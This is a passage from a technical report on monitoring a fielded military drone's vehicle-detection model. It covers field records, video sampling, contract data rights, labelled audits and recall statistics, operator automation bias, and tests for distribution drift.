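| Input, or a sample of it | What was in front of the camera? | Which vehicles the model missed, and how another version would do on the same scene |
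| Output and confidence | What did the model mark, and with what confidence? | Whether the model or the operator made an error, and whether high confidence is still a sign of a correct answer |
| Version and settings | Which software produced the output? | Whether performance changed after an update or a new threshold |
| Time and place | Where and when did the model do well or badly? | Whether errors are concentrated in one area, season or time of day |
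| Sensor state | Was the camera working normally? | Whether a poor result came from the equipment or the scene |
| Operator action | Did the operator accept, reject or ignore the detection? | Whether people rely on the model too much or too little |
| Later outcome | What was the object? | Whether the output was correct |

The items are most useful together. Suppose the model used to mark about 40 vehicles a flight and now marks 25. There may be fewer vehicles on the roads, or the drones may have moved to the desert. An update may have made the model worse, a lens may be out of focus, or an operator may have raised the threshold. With the full record, an analyst could check each explanation in an afternoon. Without the version and settings, the analyst couldn't rule out an update or a new threshold, and the programme might pay to retrain a model that was working properly.

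The output should include objects that the model detected but did not mark because its confidence was below the threshold. The operator never sees these, but they take up little space and show what the model would have marked at a lower threshold. Comparing confidence figures with later outcomes also shows whether a model is overconfident, as the Air Force's experimental target recogniser was.

The sensor state should include at least focus, exposure, zoom, temperature and fault messages. The Responsible AI checklist asks teams whether irregularities in their data came from human error, sensor error, processing error, or a natural or hostile disturbance. An image alone may not show the cause, because haze and a dirty lens can look alike. If the drone also records its altitude and camera direction, analysts can look for the same blur in other images from that camera. A blur that appears in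 every location probably comes from the lens.

An operator may reject a detection because the object is a shed, which is a model error, or because it is a civilian bus of no military interest, which the model was right to detect. A single "reject" button would record both in the same way. The screen should therefore offer at least two reasons for rejection, as well as a quick way to mark a vehicle that the model missed. *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems* (Pomales and Charnetzki, 2025) includes this kind of feedback and activity logging in a checklist of requirements for AI systems. But extra buttons take time, and a busy operator may press whichever is nearest, so the programme should try the buttons in the operational test before relying on the answers.

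An operator's acceptance of a detection is also less reliable evidence that the model was right than it may seem, because operators can come to trust a model and accept its errors. The later outcome, such as a report from a patrol that reached the vehicle, is better evidence but will be missing for most detections. The record should still have a field for the outcome, and each detection should have a permanent number so that a patrol's report arriving two weeks later can be matched with the right image.

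### How much video to keep

Most of the field record takes up little space. If the drone writes one kilobyte of detections, positions, settings and sensor readings every second, a ten-hour flight produces 36 megabytes. Video at 5 megabits a second takes up far more:

5 megabits × 36,000 seconds = 180,000 megabits = 22.5 gigabytes

A hundred flights produce 2.25 terabytes of video but 3.6 gigabytes of other records. The programme can therefore keep the other records from every flight and decide separately how much video to keep.

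Logging all the video leaves the most options open, because engineers can later run old flights through a new model or look for a kind of error that nobody had thought of at the time. Storage costs little for a small fleet, since 2.25 terabytes fits on one ordinary hard drive. It costs more to move 1,000 hours of video, protect it and pay people to review it. Storage would also be expensive for a large fleet with several high-resolution cameras on each aircraft.

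A 1 per cent random sample of the same flights is 22.5 gigabytes, or ten hours of video. Every clip is equally likely to be selected, so the sample is representative of the fleet's flying. Once people have labelled the vehicles in it, analysts can estimate recall for the whole fleet. But random sampling often misses rare events. If vehicles under camouflage nets appear in only 20 separate clips across all 100 flights, the sample has an 82 per cent chance (0.99²⁰) of missing all 20.

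With event-triggered sampling, the recorder saves a clip when something notable happens, such as the operator rejecting a detection, the camera reporting a fault, or the drone entering terrain outside its operating envelope. If the recorder always holds the last minute of video in temporary memory, it can also save the moments before the event. This method collects unusual cases without storing much video. However, it saves nothing when the model misses a vehicle and the operator doesn't notice, which may be the most important kind of error.

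Suppose the drones fly over 10,000 vehicles in the 100 flights, the model misses 1,000 of them, and operators notice 50 of the misses. An event trigger would save those 50, which would help engineers find out why the model fails, but it would not reveal the other 950. The random sample would contain about 100 vehicles and 10 misses, which gives engineers few failures to study but is enough for a rough estimate that recall is still near 90 per cent.

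The programme can also sample rare conditions more heavily, provided that it records the sampling rates. Say that 90 of the flights are over temperate terrain and 10 over desert, with equal numbers of vehicles per hour and the same recall as in the test. The programme keeps 1 per cent of the temperate video and 10 per cent of the desert video, which gives it 9 hours of one and 10 hours of the other. A simple average over this sample would put recall at 79 per cent, although the true figure for the fleet is 91 per cent. To get the right answer, analysts have to count each temperate clip 100 times and each desert clip 10 times:

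(9 × 100 × 94% + 10 × 10 × 66%) ÷ (9 × 100 + 10 × 10) = 91%

For the invented drone, the programme would probably do best to keep all the text records, a random sample of video with extra from rare conditions, and the clips that events triggered. It would also keep the full video for a period such as 30 days, in case of an accident or a late report of an error. Each clip needs to be labelled with the reason it was kept, because an analyst who mixed random and triggered clips would make the model look much worse than it is.

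### Limited radio links

A drone may be able to record far more than it can transmit. If the invented drone had 100 kilobits a second to spare on its radio link, it would need 500 hours to send the video from a ten-hour flight, but only 48 minutes to send the other records, which are text. The obvious arrangement is to transmit the text records during the flight and collect the video after landing.

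Relying on video collected after landing creates a bias, because the programme loses the video from any drone that crashes or that the enemy shoots down. Those flights probably include some of the worst weather and the most capable opponents, so the surviving video may make the model look better than it is. Sending the text records in flight reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because units sometimes restrict transmissions to stop an enemy from locating the drone. The programme should at least count the missing flights and note where they took place.

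The video on the operator's screen is also an imperfect substitute for the model's input. The model runs on board the drone and receives images straight from the camera, while the operator sees a compressed version sent by radio. If engineers replay the compressed video, the model may give different answers than it did in flight. At least some of the sample should be recorded at the point where images enter the model.

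### Classification and privacy

The Department of Defense's guidebook notes that classification can limit how data is handled and shared, leaving less for training and testing. Field records are especially sensitive because a collection of the model's misses would show an enemy how to hide from it. But if the programme restricts these records too tightly, the engineers who could repair the model may never see them. The programme can pay for some of the developer's staff to get security clearances, or prepare a less sensitive extract without locations and dates. It should settle this before fielding, since clearances and secure computers can take many months to obtain.

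Surveillance video also shows people unconnected to the mission. Pomales and Charnetzki's checklist includes privacy measures based on data protection law. Blurring faces and number plates is common, but a model may respond differently to the blurred images. The programme could keep a small set of original images under strict access rules and give most analysts blurred copies. It should also set a date for deleting video that nobody has selected.

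The operators have privacy interests too, because the log records every decision they make. If they think their commanders will use it to judge them, some may accept every detection to avoid having to justify a rejection. The data would then not show whether operators rely too heavily on the model. Keeping the monitoring log separate from personnel assessments would reduce this risk, although an investigation into a serious accident may still need to identify the operator.

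### Rights to data in the contract

A programme can have a well-designed record and still lack the legal right to use it. According to the guidebook, the department's standard contract language predates the recent growth of machine learning. Its clauses on "data" may not cover the data that developers used to train and test the model, and its clauses on "software" may not cover the model itself, so a contract can look complete but give the government neither.

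GAO found examples of this problem in its review of 13 AI purchases. The Federal Emergency Management Agency bought a system that assesses disaster damage from aerial images, but could not share the output with other federal and state bodies because it had not obtained certain data rights when it awarded the contract. A similar gap in the drone's contract could stop one service from sharing detections with another service or an independent tester.

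The Maven programme had difficulty with data rights even after years of experience. Its officials held a two-day meeting of lawyers, contracting staff and programme staff on the subject and still wanted more training. They told GAO that their early contracts lacked the requirements needed to hold vendors accountable, and that later ones had more specific terms on data ownership. Officials on some of the more established AI programmes in the review argued that the government should prioritise owning data over acquiring algorithms.

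Their advice makes sense for monitoring because, with its own field data and the right to run each version of the model on it, the government can measure performance without knowing how the developer built the model. Training data is the next priority, because testers can use it to check whether a new condition was missing from the model's training. Manual 5000.101 tells test organisations to seek more through the contract, including the trained parameters, the training methods and access to the developer's system for managing versions.

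Suppliers have reasons to resist giving access. Their training data and methods may be worth far more than they cost to copy, and some suppliers may raise their prices or decline to bid. The guidebook suggests that a programme could invite bids with different levels of access, while testers estimate how much time and money each level would save them. Inspection on the supplier's premises may be enough for training data, but it would work poorly for field records, which the programme needs every month for as long as it operates the drone, even if the supplier goes out of business.

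For the invented drone, the contract should at least:

- give the government ownership of all field recordings and model outputs, with the right to share them with other units and independent testers
- require the supplier to deliver every version of the model in a form that testers can run on their own data
- require notice of any change to the model, its settings or the software around it
- specify a documented file format that other companies' tools can read
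- pay for monitoring, data storage and updates to the cards after fielding

The file format belongs on the list because a proprietary format can make the other rights hard to use. The Responsible AI checklist advises teams to avoid such formats and to secure access for audits. If only the supplier's software can open the drone's logs, the government has to pay the supplier each time it checks the supplier's work.

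Programmes could save effort by copying contract terms that have worked elsewhere, but GAO found that the department did not systematically collect lessons from its AI purchases. The department agreed to start. It had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, according to GAO's later report on Responsible AI, so even a small set of template clauses could help many programmes.

### Instruments that no single mission needs

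Developers often add diagnostic instruments to a system while building it, then remove them before fielding to save weight, power and cooling. The guidebook argues that they may be worth keeping in AI systems because the effects of retraining are so hard to predict. It compares them to the flight recorders in commercial aircraft, which add weight and take up space on every flight although few flights need them.

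Recording burdens the current mission but mostly benefits later ones. Suppose a recorder shortens the invented drone's ten-hour flight by ten minutes. A commander watching a road tonight would rather keep the ten minutes. Over 100 flights, the fleet loses nearly 17 hours of flying, or 1.7 per cent, but gains the only evidence that could show whether the model still works. For most fleets the recorder is worth the lost time, but a commander deciding one flight at a time would rarely choose it. The programme should therefore make the decision, since it can write the recorder into the design and the contract.

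Where aircraft have no weight or power to spare, the programme could put recorders on only one drone in five, as long as it assigns those drones to missions at random. If units kept the drones made heavier by recorders for quiet sectors, the records would cover only the model's easiest missions.

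## Measuring performance when correct answers are scarce

Even with good field records, a programme can't calculate recall or precision until somebody establishes what was in the images. Testers on a range know this because they placed the vehicles themselves, but in the field nobody has a list of the vehicles, and the enemy hides as many as possible.

### Where ground truth comes from

Military ground truth often arrives late. A patrol may reach a road days after a drone reported a vehicle there, when the vehicle has gone. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) uses the term *blind period* for the time between a decision and news of its outcome. For card fraud, it lasts days or weeks, until customers report charges they didn't make. An army has no equivalent source of reports, so the blind period never ends for most of what a surveillance drone sees.

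An August 2023 article in Instrumentation & Measurement Magazine recommended that Pentagon AI systems record the outcomes of their use "if possible". Outcomes are not always available, and each source of them covers only some of the vehicles.

| Source | What it can confirm | Why it is partial |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol report | Whether an object was a vehicle, and its type | Patrols mostly go where somebody already suspects a vehicle |
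| Images taken after a strike | What the weapon hit | They cover only the objects that a unit attacked |
| Another sensor, such as radar | Some vehicles that the camera model missed | Dense forest or a good net may defeat both sensors |
| Position trackers on friendly vehicles | Exact times and places, including for missed vehicles | Friendly vehicles are often of other types and may not be hiding |

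People can also create ground truth by studying the recorded video, but this takes a lot of labour. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) describes the same problem in hospitals, where continuous checking costs too much because people often have to label the images by hand. A drone programme therefore has to choose which video to label.

### Why checking detections does not reveal misses

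Checking only the objects that the model marked takes the least work, but it does not show how many vehicles the model missed. Suppose the invented drone's model marks 100 objects in June, and analysts confirm that 90 are vehicles. In December it marks 50, and they confirm 45. Precision is 90 per cent in both months, but if 100 real vehicles passed under the drone each month, recall fell from 90 per cent to 45 per cent.

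To estimate recall, the share of vehicles present that the model detects, somebody has to search video in which the model may have found nothing. Checking the model's detections doesn't reveal the vehicles it missed. Patrol reports don't solve this problem if commanders send patrols to the places the model marked, because the programme would then have many confirmed outcomes, but nearly all for vehicles the model had found.

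### A random audit

A random audit of the invented drone could work as follows:

1. The test organisation draws clips at random from all the recorded video, including clips without detections.
2. Two labellers who work for neither the developer nor the drone unit mark every vehicle they can find. They work separately and cannot see the model's output.
3. A third person settles their disagreements.
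4. An analyst matches the model's detections to the confirmed vehicles and counts the hits and misses.

The labellers shouldn't see the model's boxes, because they might accept them too readily and search the rest of the picture less carefully. But they should have better evidence than the model had, such as the chance to replay a clip or compare it with radar. The audit should use the same rule for matching boxes to vehicles as the operational test. If the test required a box to cover at least half of the vehicle and the audit accepted any overlap, recall would rise even if the model hadn't improved.

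At ten vehicles an hour, the audit needs about 20 hours of video to find 200 vehicles. If labelling takes three times as long as watching, the two labellers will need 120 hours between them.

The labellers' disagreements need care because the vehicles people disagree about are usually the hard ones. Suppose both labellers mark the same 176 vehicles, and only one of them marks each of another 28 objects. The third person decides that 24 of the 28 are vehicles, for a total of 200. The model found 152 of the 176 undisputed vehicles but only 12 of the 24 disputed ones, so its recall is 164 ÷ 200, or 82 per cent. If the analyst had discarded the disputed objects to save time, recall would have been 152 ÷ 176, or 86 per cent, and the drone would have appeared to meet its 85 per cent requirement.

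When even the third person can't decide, the analyst should report recall twice, once counting the doubtful objects as vehicles and once leaving them out. A vehicle that both labellers miss is a worse problem because it never enters the count. Camouflage that hides a vehicle from two people probably hides it from the model too, so an audit is more likely to overstate recall than to understate it. Clips containing friendly vehicles with trackers can show how often the labellers miss vehicles.

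### Correcting for unequal sampling

Most drone video shows empty ground, so a programme may label a larger share of the clips in which the model marked something. This finds more vehicles per hour of labelling, but the analyst then has to weight the clips to account for their different sampling rates, as they would if the programme had labelled extra video from the desert.

Suppose, as an alternative to the audit above, that the programme samples 10 per cent of clips with detections and 1 per cent of clips without. In the first group labellers find 190 vehicles, of which the model detected 180. In the second they find 3, all of them missed. A simple count gives 180 ÷ 193, or 93 per cent. But each vehicle in the first group stands for 10 in the full recording, and each one in the second stands for 100:

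recall = (180 × 10) ÷ (190 × 10 + 3 × 100) = 1,800 ÷ 2,200 = 82%

The corrected figure depends heavily on three missed vehicles. It would have been 86 per cent with two and 78 per cent with four. A programme that uses this method should therefore label enough of the apparently empty clips to find more than a handful of misses.

### What 164 out of 200 shows

In the main audit every clip had the same chance of selection, so the 82 per cent needs no correction. It is still an estimate from a sample. The *Wilson interval* gives a range of plausible values for the true figure and works better than the simplest formula when a share is close to 0 or 100 per cent. If *p* is the share detected, *n* is the number of vehicles and *z* is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, the interval is:

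(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.82 and *n* = 200, this is 0.814 ± 0.053, or 76.1 to 86.7 per cent.

The 90 per cent recall from the operational test is well outside this range. The test result is uncertain too, but it came from 1,000 vehicles, and chance alone would rarely produce an eight-point gap between the two samples. The programme can be fairly confident that the drone now finds a smaller share of vehicles than it did in the test.

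The required 85 per cent is inside the range, so the audit doesn't show whether the drone still meets its requirement. If true recall were exactly 85 per cent, the drone would find 164 vehicles or fewer in about one audit in seven. To rule out 85 per cent at the same observed recall, the labellers would need about 550 vehicles. The drone would then have 451 hits, which would give an upper limit just under 85 per cent. A programme should decide before the audit what to do with an uncertain result. Otherwise, a manager who wants to avoid a re-test and a cautious commander can both cite the result in their favour, because it proves neither a failure nor a pass.

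The calculation also treats the 200 vehicles as separate trials, but ten trucks in one convoy share the same light, angle and dust, so the model may miss all of them at once. If the vehicles came in groups of four with a moderate correlation of 0.3 within each group, they would provide about as much information as 105 independent ones. The interval would widen to about 74 to 88 per cent, which still excludes the figure from testing.

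Recall can also fall even if the model hasn't deteriorated. Its baseline recall is weak in the desert, so an unchanged model would score 82 per cent if two-fifths of the audited vehicles were there. An analyst should compare recall in each type of terrain with the baseline for that terrain before anyone pays for retraining.

### Combining weekly results

A large audit every six months could leave a decline unnoticed for most of that time. Small weekly samples can reveal it sooner, but they are noisy. If labellers find 50 vehicles in a week and the model missed 9 of them, the miss rate is 18 per cent, but the 95 per cent interval runs from 10 to 31 per cent. One such week is weak evidence that the miss rate has changed from the 10 per cent measured in testing, though several in a row would be much stronger evidence.

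A *cumulative-sum chart* adds up this kind of evidence. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) traces the method to a 1954 paper by Page. Each week an analyst calculates:

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + x(t) − k)

Here x(t) is the miss rate in week t, k is an allowance for ordinary misses, and S starts at zero. The chart gives an alarm when S exceeds a limit, h. For the invented drone, h is 0.10 and k is 0.14, halfway between the tested miss rate of 0.10 and the 0.18 that the chart is meant to detect.

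| Week | Miss rate x(t) | x(t) − k | S(t) | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.04 | No |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.08 | No |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.12 | Yes |

If the miss rate stayed at 0.10, S would remain at zero. Because S cannot go below zero, a long run of good weeks doesn't delay a later alarm. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) recommends such charts for small but persistent shifts, which a check at a single point in time may miss. The analyst has to restart the chart after each alarm.

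Hospitals also have few positive cases to measure against. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) applies a cumulative-sum chart to the recall of a cancer-detection model in simulated batches of patients. Settings that reduce false alarms also delay detection, and sample size matters as much as the settings. With 50 independent vehicles a week and an unchanged miss rate of 0.10, the drone's chart would give a false alarm about once every five and a half years on average. With 20 vehicles a week and the same settings, it would give one about every 19 weeks, and the staff might soon stop taking it seriously. A small fleet would need a higher limit, which would make alarms slower.

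A move to the desert would also set off the chart's alarm, and the alarm would be correct, because the drone would be missing more vehicles. The analyst could keep a separate chart for each type of terrain to find out whether the model had changed as well. If labels arrive late, the analyst should enter them under the week of the flight, because entering them under the week they arrived would make an old problem look new.

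### Estimating accuracy without labels

Several methods are meant to avoid labelling by estimating a model's performance from its own output. The simplest takes the model's average confidence as an estimate of its accuracy. The two are equal if the model is *calibrated*, meaning that, for example, 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence are correct. But models tend to be overconfident on unfamiliar data, so the estimate is often too high.

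In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022) proposed an improvement called average thresholded confidence. Suppose an image classifier was right on 90 per cent of its test images. An engineer finds the level that the model's confidence exceeded on 90 per cent of those images, say 0.62. If its confidence exceeds 0.62 on only 81 per cent of images from the field, its estimated accuracy there is 81 per cent.

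Another method compares two models trained separately for the same task. When they give different answers, at least one is wrong, so more disagreement suggests more errors. In *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared these methods on 18 sets of images that differed from the training data. They also tested a new method that checks the model's answers against a reference built partly from a large general-purpose model. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true error rates, in percentage points.

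| Method | All 18 test sets | Satellite images from other times and regions |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 12.3 | 4.0 |
| Disagreement between models | 14.9 | 6.0 |
| Thresholded confidence (two versions) | 8.5 | 2.3 to 2.6 |
| Check against a general-purpose model | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The satellite-image results are encouraging for surveillance, but those models classified whole images, and a vehicle detector must also locate the objects. Yoo, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability*, tested four vehicle detectors on ten civilian datasets. A detector typically proposes many overlapping boxes and then discards most of them. Their method compares the discarded boxes with those the detector keeps, on the theory that a cluster of confident boxes indicates a real object. Its estimates of mean average precision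 were typically off by 4.6 points, against about 9.2 for the two methods based on average and thresholded confidence. Mean average precision combines precision and recall over a range of settings, so a programme could not compare it directly with an 85 per cent recall requirement.

Recall on its own appears to be much harder to estimate. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) adjusted confidence separately for each class of object, because models are often too confident about common classes and not confident enough about rare ones. Across three image-classification tasks and 197 kinds of change in the data, their method reduced the average error in estimated accuracy from 4.9 points to 3.1, and in estimated recall from 19.4 points to 15.8. The remaining error in recall is almost twice the eight-point fall in the drone's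 audit. The error may be larger still for a detector, because a vehicle it misses completely has no confidence score to adjust.

### When these estimates fail

Garg and colleagues proved that no method can estimate accuracy from unlabelled data without assumptions about how the data has changed. A common assumption, according to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), is that the inputs may change but the relation between an input and its correct answer does not. This holds fairly well when haze covers a familiar road, but it fails when an enemy puts out inflatable trucks that look like real ones. The images and the model's confidence then stay the same while the correct answer changes from "vehicle" to "not a vehicle".

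Solozobov demonstrated the problem with about 590,000 card transactions and simulated blind periods of 30 to 180 days. The indirect indicators detected every change that affected the inputs but missed the one in which fraud followed a new pattern while the inputs looked the same. The data were civilian and the changes were artificial, but adversaries are at least as likely to imitate normal inputs in war as in fraud.

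The estimates can also fail after an ordinary change of location. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten methods with 1,444 models and 29 datasets, and counted a method as effective if it ranked the models in nearly the right order. Nine of the ten were effective on two sets of small images with artificial blur, noise and similar faults added, but none was effective on two sets of wildlife photographs from cameras in new locations. Sending a drone to another region is more like moving the wildlife cameras than adding artificial blur, so a supplier's good results on blurred images are weak evidence that a method will work after such a move. Even with a correct ranking, a programme would not know how many vehicles the drone was missing.

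Comparing models does not reveal mistakes that they share. Two detectors trained on the same summer images may both overlook white vehicles in snow, and because they agree, they would appear accurate. Comparing a model with a compressed copy of itself takes little extra computing but may add nothing. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) tested this with a small language model, measuring how well disagreement separated wrong answers from right ones on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Disagreement scored 0.684, almost the same as the model's own uncertainty, which scored 0.682.

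These methods are still useful for deciding when to label. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues advise users to review or label more data when estimated performance falls below the acceptable level, when different confidence measures disagree, or when the mix of classes differs from the original data. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (Koebler, Decker and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar rule to gradual change, requesting labels as its performance estimate becomes less certain. The invented drone's next audit should move earlier if the estimate is poor but stay on schedule if it is good.

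### What operator overrides can show

Operators check the model's output all day, and the programme can see their decisions without waiting for an audit. A sudden rise in rejected detections after a software update is a good reason to examine the new version. But an override shows only that the operator disagreed with the model, and the operator may be wrong. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

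A low override rate is harder to interpret, because it may mean that the model is good or that the operators have stopped checking. *Automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on automated output, can lead people to follow a system's wrong advice and to overlook problems it fails to flag, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

Suppose 20 of every 100 detections by the invented drone's model are false, and attentive operators reject 18 of them. A year later, 30 of every 100 are false, but the operators have come to trust the model and reject only 12. The override rate has fallen by a third while false detections have risen by half. A manager who watched only the overrides would conclude that the model had improved. The problem may be worst with good models. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more of these errors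 when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

Their own experiment suggests that trained users can do better. They gave 236 West Point cadets and 702 members of the public a target-identification task, then showed them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and let them change their answers. The cadets' trust in the algorithm matched its reliability better than the public's did. The researchers think training is a likely reason but could not prove it. The cadets were also answering a survey that took a median of 12 minutes. An operator eight hours into a shift, after months with a model that is usually right, may behave differently. The experiment also didn't test whether people notice a target when the system gives no alert, which matters most for recall.

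The programme can use the random audit to interpret the overrides by comparing the labellers' findings for each audited clip with what the operator did at the time. If the operators rejected 90 per cent of the false detections last year and reject 40 per cent now, the fall in overrides is a warning that they are catching a smaller share of the model's false detections. The comparison also shows how many of the model's misses the operators noticed. If they noticed 10 of the 36 in the invented audit, the drone and its operator together found 174 of the 200 vehicles, or 87 per cent. An operational test of the whole system should also have measured this combined detection rate, so that the programme has a baseline.

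## Detecting changes in the operating environment

An audit with human labels measures how well a fielded model works, but it can take weeks. New images arrive with every flight, and a programme can compare them with the images from the operational test without labelling them first. A large difference means the test results may no longer apply, but it doesn't show whether the model now makes more mistakes. Alexander (2023), in *DOT&E Initiatives for Adequate Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, listed detecting such shifts among the research needs of the operational test director's office, where she was chief AI officer.

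### Three types of drift

DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, a guide to an open-source library for testing image models, divides drift into three types, according to which of three probability distributions changes. Let X be an image and Y be the correct answer for it. P(X) describes how often each kind of image occurs, P(Y) describes how common each class of object is, and P(Y given X) describes how likely each answer is to be correct for a particular image.

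| Type | What changes | Example for the invented drone | Visible without ground truth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The inputs, P(X) | Fog covers roads that were clear in the tests | Yes, by comparing images |
| Label shift | How common each class is, P(Y) | Military vehicles fall from half of the traffic to a fifth | Partly, from the model's output |
| Concept drift | The relation between input and correct answer, P(Y given X) | The enemy starts to carry troops in an ordinary civilian van | No, if the images look the same |

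Label shift is only partly visible because an analyst has to assume that the model still makes errors at the same rates. Suppose the drone's model also sorts vehicles into military and civilian. In the test, it called 90 per cent of military vehicles military, and 10 per cent of civilian ones. In the field, it calls 26 per cent of all vehicles military. If *t* is the true share of military vehicles, then:

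0.90 × *t* + 0.10 × (1 − *t*) = 0.26, so *t* = 20%

But if haze has cut the first rate from 90 to 50 per cent, the same output means that 40 per cent of the vehicles are military. The analyst's estimate would be wrong by a factor of two, and nothing in the model's output would indicate the error.

Real events often combine the types of change. When a drone moves to the desert, its camera records different ground and probably a different mix of vehicles. An equipment fault, such as a dirty lens, can also look like a change in the world. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* separates changes in the population from faults in the data pipeline. In experiments with simulated faults, this generally improved estimates of how well the model was performing and how much a repair would help.

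### The population stability index

The *population stability index* compares how a stream of data divides into categories now with how it divided before. Banks use it to check whether loan applicants still resemble the people on whom they built a credit score. The calculation has four steps:

1. Divide the data into categories, or *bins*.
2. Find each bin's share of the baseline and its share of the new data.
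3. For each bin, multiply the change in share by the natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old one.
4. Add up the results.

In the hypothetical drone's operational test, 70 per cent of the vehicles were in temperate terrain, 20 per cent in urban terrain and 10 per cent in desert. Suppose the shares are now 30, 20 and 50 per cent.

| Terrain | Share in test | Share now | Change | ln(now ÷ test) | Contribution |
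|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperate | 0.70 | 0.30 | −0.40 | −0.847 | 0.339 |
| Urban | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Desert | 0.10 | 0.50 | +0.40 | 1.609 | 0.644 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | | | 0.98 |

Many companies set the alarm threshold at 0.2, so 0.98 indicates a very large shift. But the index doesn't show whether a shift helps or hurts the model's performance. If the drone moved from the desert back to its original mix, the index would again be 0.98, but the model would find more vehicles than it did in the desert.

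The index also fails when a bin was empty in the baseline, because the calculation divides by zero. Analysts usually substitute a small number, but the result depends heavily on which number they choose. If the drone encounters snow for the first time, it is simpler to report that snow is outside the operating envelope.

### Whether the new terrain explains the fall in recall

The index shows that the terrain has changed. To find out how much this matters, an analyst can take the recall from the test in each type of terrain and weight it by the new shares:

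0.30 × 94% + 0.20 × 88% + 0.50 × 66% = 78.8%

The random audit put recall at 82 per cent, with an interval from 76.1 to 86.7 per cent. The prediction is inside that interval, so the new mix alone could explain the fall from 90 per cent.

This calculation assumes that recall within each type of terrain hasn't changed, and the overall figure isn't enough to confirm that. Suppose the audit's 200 vehicles were divided among the terrain types in the new proportions, and the model's results were as follows.

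| Terrain | Vehicles in audit | Hits expected from the test | Hits found | Recall in audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperate | 60 | 56 | 48 | 80% |
| Urban | 40 | 35 | 34 | 85% |
| Desert | 100 | 66 | 82 | 82% |
| All | 200 | 158 | 164 | 82% |

(The expected hits are rounded separately, so they don't add up exactly.) The total is close to the prediction, but recall has fallen by 14 points in temperate terrain and risen by 16 in the desert. An analyst who checked only the total would have missed that something had changed in both places.

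Predicting recall also requires each terrain's share of the vehicles, but without labels the programme knows only each terrain's share of the video. If half of the video came from the desert but roads elsewhere carried twice as many vehicles an hour, only a third of the vehicles would be in the desert. The predicted recall would then be 83.1 per cent.

### The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test

Terrain divides naturally into a few categories, but brightness, contrast and sharpness are continuous, and an index for them would depend on where the analyst drew the boundaries between bins. The *Kolmogorov-Smirnov test* avoids bins. For brightness, it works like this:

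1. At every level of brightness, find the share of baseline images that are at that level or darker.
2. Do the same for the new images.
3. Find the level at which the two shares differ most. This largest gap is the test statistic, D.
4. Compare D with the gap that chance could produce in samples of this size.

With *n* baseline images and *m* new ones, chance alone produces a gap larger than this about 1 per cent of the time:

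1.63 × √((*n* + *m*) ÷ (*n* × *m*))

Suppose the gap is largest at a brightness of 40, with 30 per cent of the baseline images and 55 per cent of the new ones at that level or darker. D is then 0.25. With 1,000 baseline images and 100 new ones, the threshold is 0.17, so the test gives an alarm. With only 30 new images, the threshold is 0.30 and the same gap gives no alarm. With 10,000 images in each group, the threshold falls to 0.023, and the test can give an alarm for a difference too small to affect the model. DataEval warns about both problems and advises users to judge the size of a shift as well as its statistical significance.

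The formula also assumes independent images, so the analyst should take frames from different flights where possible.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is most sensitive to changes in the middle of a distribution. The related *Cramér-von Mises test* adds up the squared gaps between the two cumulative distributions at every level instead of using only the largest gap, so it is better at finding small changes spread over the whole range, such as those from an ageing sensor. The *Anderson-Darling test* gives more weight to the extremes and can pick up a few very dark or very bright images.

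All three tests examine one measurement at a time. Suppose the bright images in the baseline were sharp and the dark ones blurred, and the reverse is now true. The distributions of brightness and sharpness could each be unchanged, so separate tests would not detect the change.

### Comparing image features

*Maximum mean discrepancy* compares many measurements together. It usually starts with a neural network that turns each image into a list of numbers, its *features*, which describe shapes and textures better than raw pixels do. The steps are:

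1. Run the baseline images and the new images through the same network.
2. Calculate the similarity of every pair of images from the distance between their features. A common formula is exp(−distance² ÷ 2σ²), which gives 1 for identical features and approaches 0 for very different ones.
3. Average the similarities within the baseline, within the new images, and between the two groups.
4. Add the two averages from within the groups and subtract twice the average between them.
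5. Mix all the images, split them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and repeat the calculation, perhaps 1,000 times.

If the average similarity is 0.60 within the baseline, 0.58 within the new images and 0.50 between the groups, the result is 0.60 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18. If the two groups came from the same source, all three averages would be about equal and the result would be near zero. The random splits show how much the result can differ from zero by chance. If fewer than 10 of the 1,000 splits reach 0.18, the difference is significant at the 1 per cent level.

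The analyst must choose σ, which sets how close two images must be to count as similar, and a poor choice can hide a real shift. Doubling the number of images also quadruples the number of comparisons, so large image sets take a lot of computation.

Another approach is to train a classifier to tell old data from new. An analyst labels the baseline images 0 and the new images 1, trains the classifier on part of the collection, and tests it on the rest. The usual score is the *AUROC*, which here is the probability that the classifier rates a random new image as more likely to be new than a random old image. A score near 0.5 means the classifier can't tell the two sets apart, and a score near 1 means they are easy to separate.

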